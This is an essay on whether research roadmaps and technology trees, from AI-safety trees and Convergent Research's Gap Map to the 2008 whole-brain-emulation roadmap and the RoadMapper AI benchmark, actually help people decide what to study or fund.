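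Cammarata, who works for the interpretability company Goodfire, calls his view a working hypothesis. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) support it in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reporting that people can describe neurons in language models concisely and predict when they will fire. There is also support from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came from an Anthropic fellowship, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

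The commenter who worried about new designs was therefore right that they matter, but in this case they made level 1 easier. Hubinger had mostly left design out of his tree because he didn't expect it to be enough.

The two teams' decisions are evidence against his advice to concentrate on the lowest levels. They are weaker evidence about the links, since a team may drop a problem because progress is slow and still believe somebody has to solve it.

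### Catalogues of alignment research

Most other maps of alignment research are catalogues, which leave out dependencies and so avoid disputes about them. A student who wants to build lie detectors for language models can't tell from a catalogue whether to start now or work on level 1 first.

Gavin Leech and colleagues compiled the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* from a year of papers and forum posts. They call it shallow because they spent only an hour or two on each entry and aren't specialists in most of the subjects. The review sorts research by agenda and describes how each agenda might make AI safer, its general approach, some of the people involved and roughly how many work on it full-time. The page *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 11 papers on lie and deception detectors and 33 on reverse engineering. These counts don't show whether lie detection is neglected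 or just difficult, or whether it has to wait for progress in reverse engineering.

The lists of names are only partly useful to the student, since the entry on pragmatic interpretability includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers. The compilers admit that their interpretability section "isn't very conceptually clean" and refer readers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) for a stronger framework. *Open Problems*, whose contributors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other institutions, groups problems by whether they concern the methods, their applications or their place in society. It would give the student a better idea of what is wrong with present methods, but it doesn't set out an order for fixing the problems.

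The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities grew out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore, attended by researchers from several countries. The first edition combined their views with an earlier international report on AI safety. It divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Lie detection could help with any of these. The student would learn which problems people from rival companies and countries agree are worth working on, which could help in a grant application, but not which to tackle first. The document is also unlikely to include the view that a popular line of research is hopeless, because so many people have to approve it.

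AISafety.com maps organisations instead of problems. Its maintainers draw them as places in an imaginary landscape, grouped by activity, such as research, governance, funding or training. Visitors can suggest additions. The student could find a course or a possible employer there in ten minutes, but unlike the secure AI tree, the map doesn't connect organisations to the technical challenges they work on. It also doesn't show whether lie detection can go ahead without level 1.

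## Does such a map help people choose what to study or fund?

A map can help people choose by showing where a little progress would most advance the goal. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes the tasks are independent, meaning success at one doesn't change the chances of success at the others.

A couple want to open a restaurant. They need a licence (A), a chef they can afford (B), and money from either a bank (C) or an investor (D). They put the chances at 0.9 for the licence, 0.2 for the chef, and 0.5 each for the bank and the investor. The chance of getting money from at least one of them is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the chance that the restaurant opens is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.135.

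A week's work would raise any one of these chances by 0.1, and according to the couple's map, they should spend it on the chef. But they have forgotten the landlord (E), who must approve a kitchen flue and has only a 0.1 chance of agreeing.

| Where the week goes | Gain, according to their map | Gain, once the landlord counts |
|---|---|---|
| A, licence | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| B, chef | 0.0675 | 0.00675 |
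| C, bank | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| E, landlord | not on the map | 0.0135 |

The restaurant's real chance is 0.0135, and a week spent on the chef raises it by only a tenth as much as the couple expected. They should have visited the landlord first. They chose wrongly because their map was missing a link, even though every link they drew was correct.

Misreading a link can do similar damage. Suppose there is no landlord problem and the investor has a 0.9 chance of paying. A week spent on the bank then adds only 0.0018 if either source of money is enough, but 0.0162 if the couple need both. So it matters that King's longevity chart doesn't distinguish "and" from "or". The couple also needed to know the chances and costs, which neither King nor Hubinger attached to their links.

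### Starting from physical limits

Adam Marblestone, a biophysicist by training, uses a roadmapping method that relies less on opinion. Effective Thesis' *Roadmapping research*, a guide for students, describes the steps. The mapmaker picks a measurable goal and lists every approach to it, including those nobody has tried. The mapmaker then works out the physical limits of each approach, asks why present technology falls short of them, and looks for ways around the obstacles.

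*Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) applied this to recording every neuron in a living mouse's brain a thousand times a second. A mouse has about 75 million neurons, so even one bit per neuron per reading makes 75 billion bits a second, which they round up to 100 billion. They also estimate that a steady 40 milliwatts would warm the brain by about 2°C, roughly the most it can tolerate for hours. A device in the brain that handled all the data could therefore use at most 0.4 trillionths of a joule per bit. They conclude that tiny wireless recorders would work only if electronics became far more efficient, and that infrared light or ultrasound might carry the data out better than radio.

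Anyone who doubts the conclusion can redo the calculations, which isn't possible with a specialist's hunch. Marblestone and colleagues call their assumptions first approximations and suspect that their heat limit is too strict. The analysis has aged well because a mouse brain's ability to shed heat doesn't change, unlike the companies in a field. A 2025 review, *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, still relies on the analysis.

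Physical limits can rule out a route, but they can't show that one of the remaining routes will work. They are also hard to find for some goals. Marblestone (2025), in *A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping*, points out that nobody has a "physics" of intelligence, so it would have been hard to plan a route to a program that plays Go as well as people do. Hubinger's interpretability tree has the same difficulty, since its arrows depend on arguments about what it takes to understand a model.

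The guide also distinguishes a technical roadmap, which sets out possible routes to a goal, from an opportunity analysis, which estimates how much good additional money would do. The couple's list of requirements was a technical roadmap, and the gains in the table were an opportunity analysis. Foresight's trees are mostly technical roadmaps, but a funder also needs an opportunity analysis.

### From gaps to funded organisations

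Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded the nonprofit Convergent Research in 2021 to turn such gaps into projects. According to Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology*, Marblestone was its chief executive until 1 December 2026, when he moved to an advisory role. The nonprofit sets up focused research organisations, temporary teams that build a tool or dataset other scientists need. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone and Gamick describe the first ones as having 10 to 30 full-time staff, budgets of $20 million to $50 million, and lifespans of three to seven years.

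Convergent Research uses the tech tree to choose which gaps to fill, and prefers those near the trunk, where one new capability would support many branches. It estimates that 100 to 200 missing capabilities would suit the kind of organisation it launches. It has launched almost a dozen so far and raised almost $400 million from more than 30 donors and institutions.

This is much more money than anyone has tied to a Foresight tree, but it is hard to tell how much of it was given because of the maps. The clearest case began with a 2018 paper by Harrison Specht and Nikolai Slavov, which set out ways to make measuring the proteins in single cells far more sensitive and much faster. Marblestone credits the paper with leading to the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, which has since described methods for running nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. Slavov went on to lead the institute,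 so a donor may have been persuaded by the roadmap or may have trusted Slavov enough to fund him without it.

The other success Marblestone and Gamick emphasise is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Convergent identified it early as a gap worth filling, and it has since become central to AI work on proofs. They say this began as a hunch that better tools for mathematics would help many other fields. It was a good hunch, but Lean already existed and had enthusiastic users, so some of this progress would have happened anyway.

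Convergent also had to give up detailed long-range planning within its projects. The teams began with fixed, measurable milestones in the style of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Their leaders found they couldn't predict the right milestones years ahead, and now revise near-term goals several times a year. If a team with one goal and a few years to reach it has to revise its plans, a map of a whole field probably needs revising too.

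Convergent Research published its Gap Map on 15 April 2025. The map covers 20 fields and draws on hundreds of conversations. It links gaps to capabilities that could fill them, and links those capabilities to papers, funders and groups already working on them. Convergent warns that the map is neither a comprehensive survey nor a prioritised roadmap, though it hopes to add some indication of urgency or impact. A donor can use the map to find candidates for funding but has to rank them herself.

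Some entries need checking. One in Convergent Research's *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0* describes cryosleep as "the only way" to leave the solar system within a lifetime, short of travelling faster than light. Voyager 1 reached interstellar space 35 years after launch. The entry is presumably about reaching another star, but a much faster ship, still slower than light, would be another way to do that.

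Convergent uses open calls as well as maps. Together with ARIA, a British research agency, it invited proposals in areas the agency had chosen, and received nearly 100. Five teams took part in a six-month residency to develop their ideas. The partners have since launched two organisations, Meridial and Echo Labs, according to Manchester Times' *Convergent Research and ARIA Launch Two New UK Focused Research Organizations*. An open call lets researchers point out gaps that the mapmakers missed, and it also helps find people who want to do the work.

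### Has a Foresight tree led to any funding?

No grant, prize or project is publicly known to have come from a Foresight tree. The institute announced a first round of bounties in 2022 but didn't report any winners in that announcement. It gives grants for AI security, which its newest tree covers, but that doesn't show that anyone used the tree to choose the grants. Convergent Research lists Foresight among its funders without mentioning a tree.

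After five years of mapping, there is no public example of a donor or student making a good choice because of one of the maps, which is evidence that the trees haven't had much influence on funding. Some may have done so without telling anyone. Foresight could easily find out by asking grant applicants whether a tree had led them to their project.

### A roadmap from 2008

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, drew a roadmap that is now old enough to check against later progress. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes what it would take to scan a brain and run a working copy, or emulation, on a computer. The emulation would have to reproduce the brain's internal processes as well as its behaviour. The roadmap divides the job into scanning the brain, turning the scans into a model, and running the model. Its milestones include emulations of a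 worm, an insect or snail, a mouse and finally a person.

Nobody has emulated the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, partly because its movement makes them hard to record. Researchers have recorded at most about half of its neurons at once, and less than a third when it crawls freely, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). The fruit fly has some 140,000 neurons, but in 2024 a group at Berkeley used its complete wiring diagram to model how it feeds and grooms itself. Most of the simulated neurons were inactive, so this wasn't an emulation either. Still, a funder who thought the worm had to be emulated first would have held back useful work on the fly.

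Sandberg and Bostrom had allowed for this when they wrote that the first emulated animal might be more complex than a worm. They also saw few cases in which one technology had to be finished before work on another could begin. This view would have disappointed a funder looking for a single bottleneck, but it has held up well, because recording, mapping and simulation have since advanced in parallel.

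They were also right about where outside money would help. They expected the computer industry to supply faster machines without encouragement from neuroscientists, and it did. They thought the areas most in need of support included scanning large volumes of tissue, identifying cells automatically and working out from images what the cells do. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still describes the last of these as unsolved.

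The biggest change since 2008 is that recording activity in living brains has become a main task, which it wasn't when planning began. Sandberg and Bostrom left open whether scans of dead tissue would reveal enough about how neurons behave. So far they don't, and Zanichelli and colleagues list recording brain activity as one of three core capabilities, alongside mapping the brain's structure and running the model.

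Cost estimates have gone out of date faster. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain to map its connections would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that manually correcting the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, an AI tool that Schons credits with reducing this manual correction about 80-fold. Dividing Wellcome's estimate for correction by 80 gives roughly $90 million to $260 million. Schons now puts the cost of the whole map at about $100 million in one passage and in the low hundreds of millions in another, though nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain in this way.

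A funder who read the Wellcome report in 2023 would have correctly identified the bottleneck but misjudged its cost by a factor of dozens. She might then have funded a tool like PATHFINDER, an excellent choice, or dismissed the whole project as hopeless. Schons found the idea of brain emulation absurd at the time.

The roadmap gave the field a shared definition of emulation and a baseline for measuring progress. Much of the progress itself came from better microscopes, AI and graphics chips, so it is hard to credit the roadmap with it. The roadmap hasn't attracted many people to the field either, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 work directly on brain emulation.

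### Roadmaps in industry and government

The semiconductor industry has used roadmaps for decades, and Marblestone includes the current one among his team's favourites. In the early 2000s the industry's planners expected processors to pass 10 gigahertz by about 2010, but heat kept most of them below 4. An analysis of physical limits should catch this kind of error. The roadmap was still useful, because it helped chip makers and their suppliers prepare for the same generation of chips at the same time. Ageing research has no such chain of companies that must be ready together, so an equally inaccurate map would be less useful there.

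O'Sullivan, Phaal and Featherston report in *Agile Roadmapping* that public agencies also have difficulty turning the evidence from foresight exercises into strategies and research plans. They propose a more adaptive kind of roadmapping, similar to the way Convergent's teams now revise their goals during a project. Revising a map helps when it is out of date, but an agency that has committed its budget for three years can't do much with a better map in the second year.

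### The case for unplanned search

The AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman object to planning towards distant goals. In their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that the steps towards a great discovery rarely resemble the discovery, so people who aim for it miss those steps. They had earlier tested a version of this claim with simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends that seemed to lead to the exit. The robots solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs when selected for getting closer to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when selected for doing something new, regardless of the exit.

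The history of brain mapping partly supports them. In 2008 electron microscopes seemed to be the only instruments sharp enough to show the connections between neurons. In 2015 researchers reported that they could make the tissue swell, using a material like the one in nappies, until an ordinary light microscope was enough. A tree drawn beforehand would probably have missed both this route and optogenetics.

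But a donor with $30 million can't fail thousands of times almost for free, as a robot in a simulated maze can. Stanley and Lehman also accept planning for modest goals, where the next step is already clear. Some planners also look for surprises on purpose. Effective Thesis relays the advice to imagine the opposite of what everyone else is doing, such as swelling the tissue instead of zooming in with a microscope.

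Funding tools that many other technologies in the tree depend on is a reasonable compromise, because a funder can plan the tool and leave the discoveries to the people who use it. Marblestone and Gamick point out that cheap DNA sequencing led to many uses that its developers never anticipated. They also think that most research should stay in universities, companies and other existing institutions, where much of it can remain unplanned.

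### Blind spots, crowding and age

Experts in one field often share assumptions, so asking thirty of them may be little better than asking three. Marblestone recommends inviting both frustrated specialists and newcomers, and keeping routes on the map even if some participants don't believe in them. This should help, but the organiser still chooses whom to invite, and probably won't think of someone from a field whose relevance nobody has noticed.

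A shared map can make people more likely to neglect a problem it omits. Suppose ten friends offer to help with the restaurant. Without a map, one of them might happen to talk to the landlord. If all ten use the couple's map, which leaves the landlord out, they will all look for a chef, and the later ones will call people who have already refused. Foresight and Convergent reduce this duplication by listing who already works on each problem, but such a list can't help anyone find a problem that isn't on the map. Crowding is hardly a danger in brain emulation, but it is a greater one in interpretability, where a few large laboratories employ many of the researchers and two of those laboratories have recently moved in the same direction.

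AI also makes maps go out of date faster, as PATHFINDER did with the Wellcome estimate. Schons doubts that AI will speed up every step of brain emulation, because dozens of steps depend on earlier ones and many involve handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. Suppose a project needs eight years of correction by hand and two years of imaging. Making correction 80 times faster would cut the total from ten years to 2.1, and after that even instant correction would save only five more weeks. A map of dependencies helps here by showing that imaging is the new bottleneck, provided somebody updates the map.

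Even an updated map leaves much uncertainty. Schons's optimistic guess is that a convincing mouse emulation will be possible in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that either could easily cost ten times as much, and that the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer.

### Roadmaps written by AI

If AI could also draw the maps, people could redraw them often. *RoadMapper* (2026), from researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and other institutions, tests whether AI can draw such maps. The researchers took 1,705 research problems from dissertations in ten fields, including agronomy, computer science and literature. For each problem, experts wrote a reference roadmap with help from a language model. A link in these roadmaps means that one task is part of another, so they are closer to detailed outlines than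 to technology trees.

The system divides the work among six AI agents. One drafts a roadmap and another improves it with techniques from a library of 8,436 entries. Two more criticise the logic and the level of detail, a fifth revises the draft, and a sixth scores the result. The cycle of criticism and revision stops when the score reaches 80 out of 100, or after five rounds.

The researchers then used four measures to score how closely each finished roadmap resembled the experts' version. Two of them compare only the roadmaps' shape. For example, if the experts' roadmap has three levels and the system's has four, the depth score is (1 − 1/3) × 100, or about 67. The researchers used a language model to score the other two, which cover the key steps and the logic.

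DeepSeek-V3.2, one of 11 models tested, scored an average of 72.1 when given a plain request and 79.6 when used with the full system. The score for key steps was lower, at about 66 in English and 68 in Chinese, because good marks for shape raised the average. Seven experts compared roadmaps in pairs and preferred the system's in 86% of cases. The system took 84% less time than human experts.

The saving in time is impressive, but the scores are weak evidence that the roadmaps would help anyone choose what to study or fund. The experts consulted the finished dissertations when they wrote the references, so a system that found a better route would score lower for it. The library of techniques came from the same dissertations, so the system could look up part of the answer unless the researchers withheld each problem's own dissertation. Nobody followed the roadmaps to see whether they led to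 better research.

Stronger models would probably score higher on *RoadMapper*'s test without removing any of these problems. A harder test would be to give a system only papers published before 2015, ask it how to map a mouse brain, and check whether it suggests making the tissue swell.
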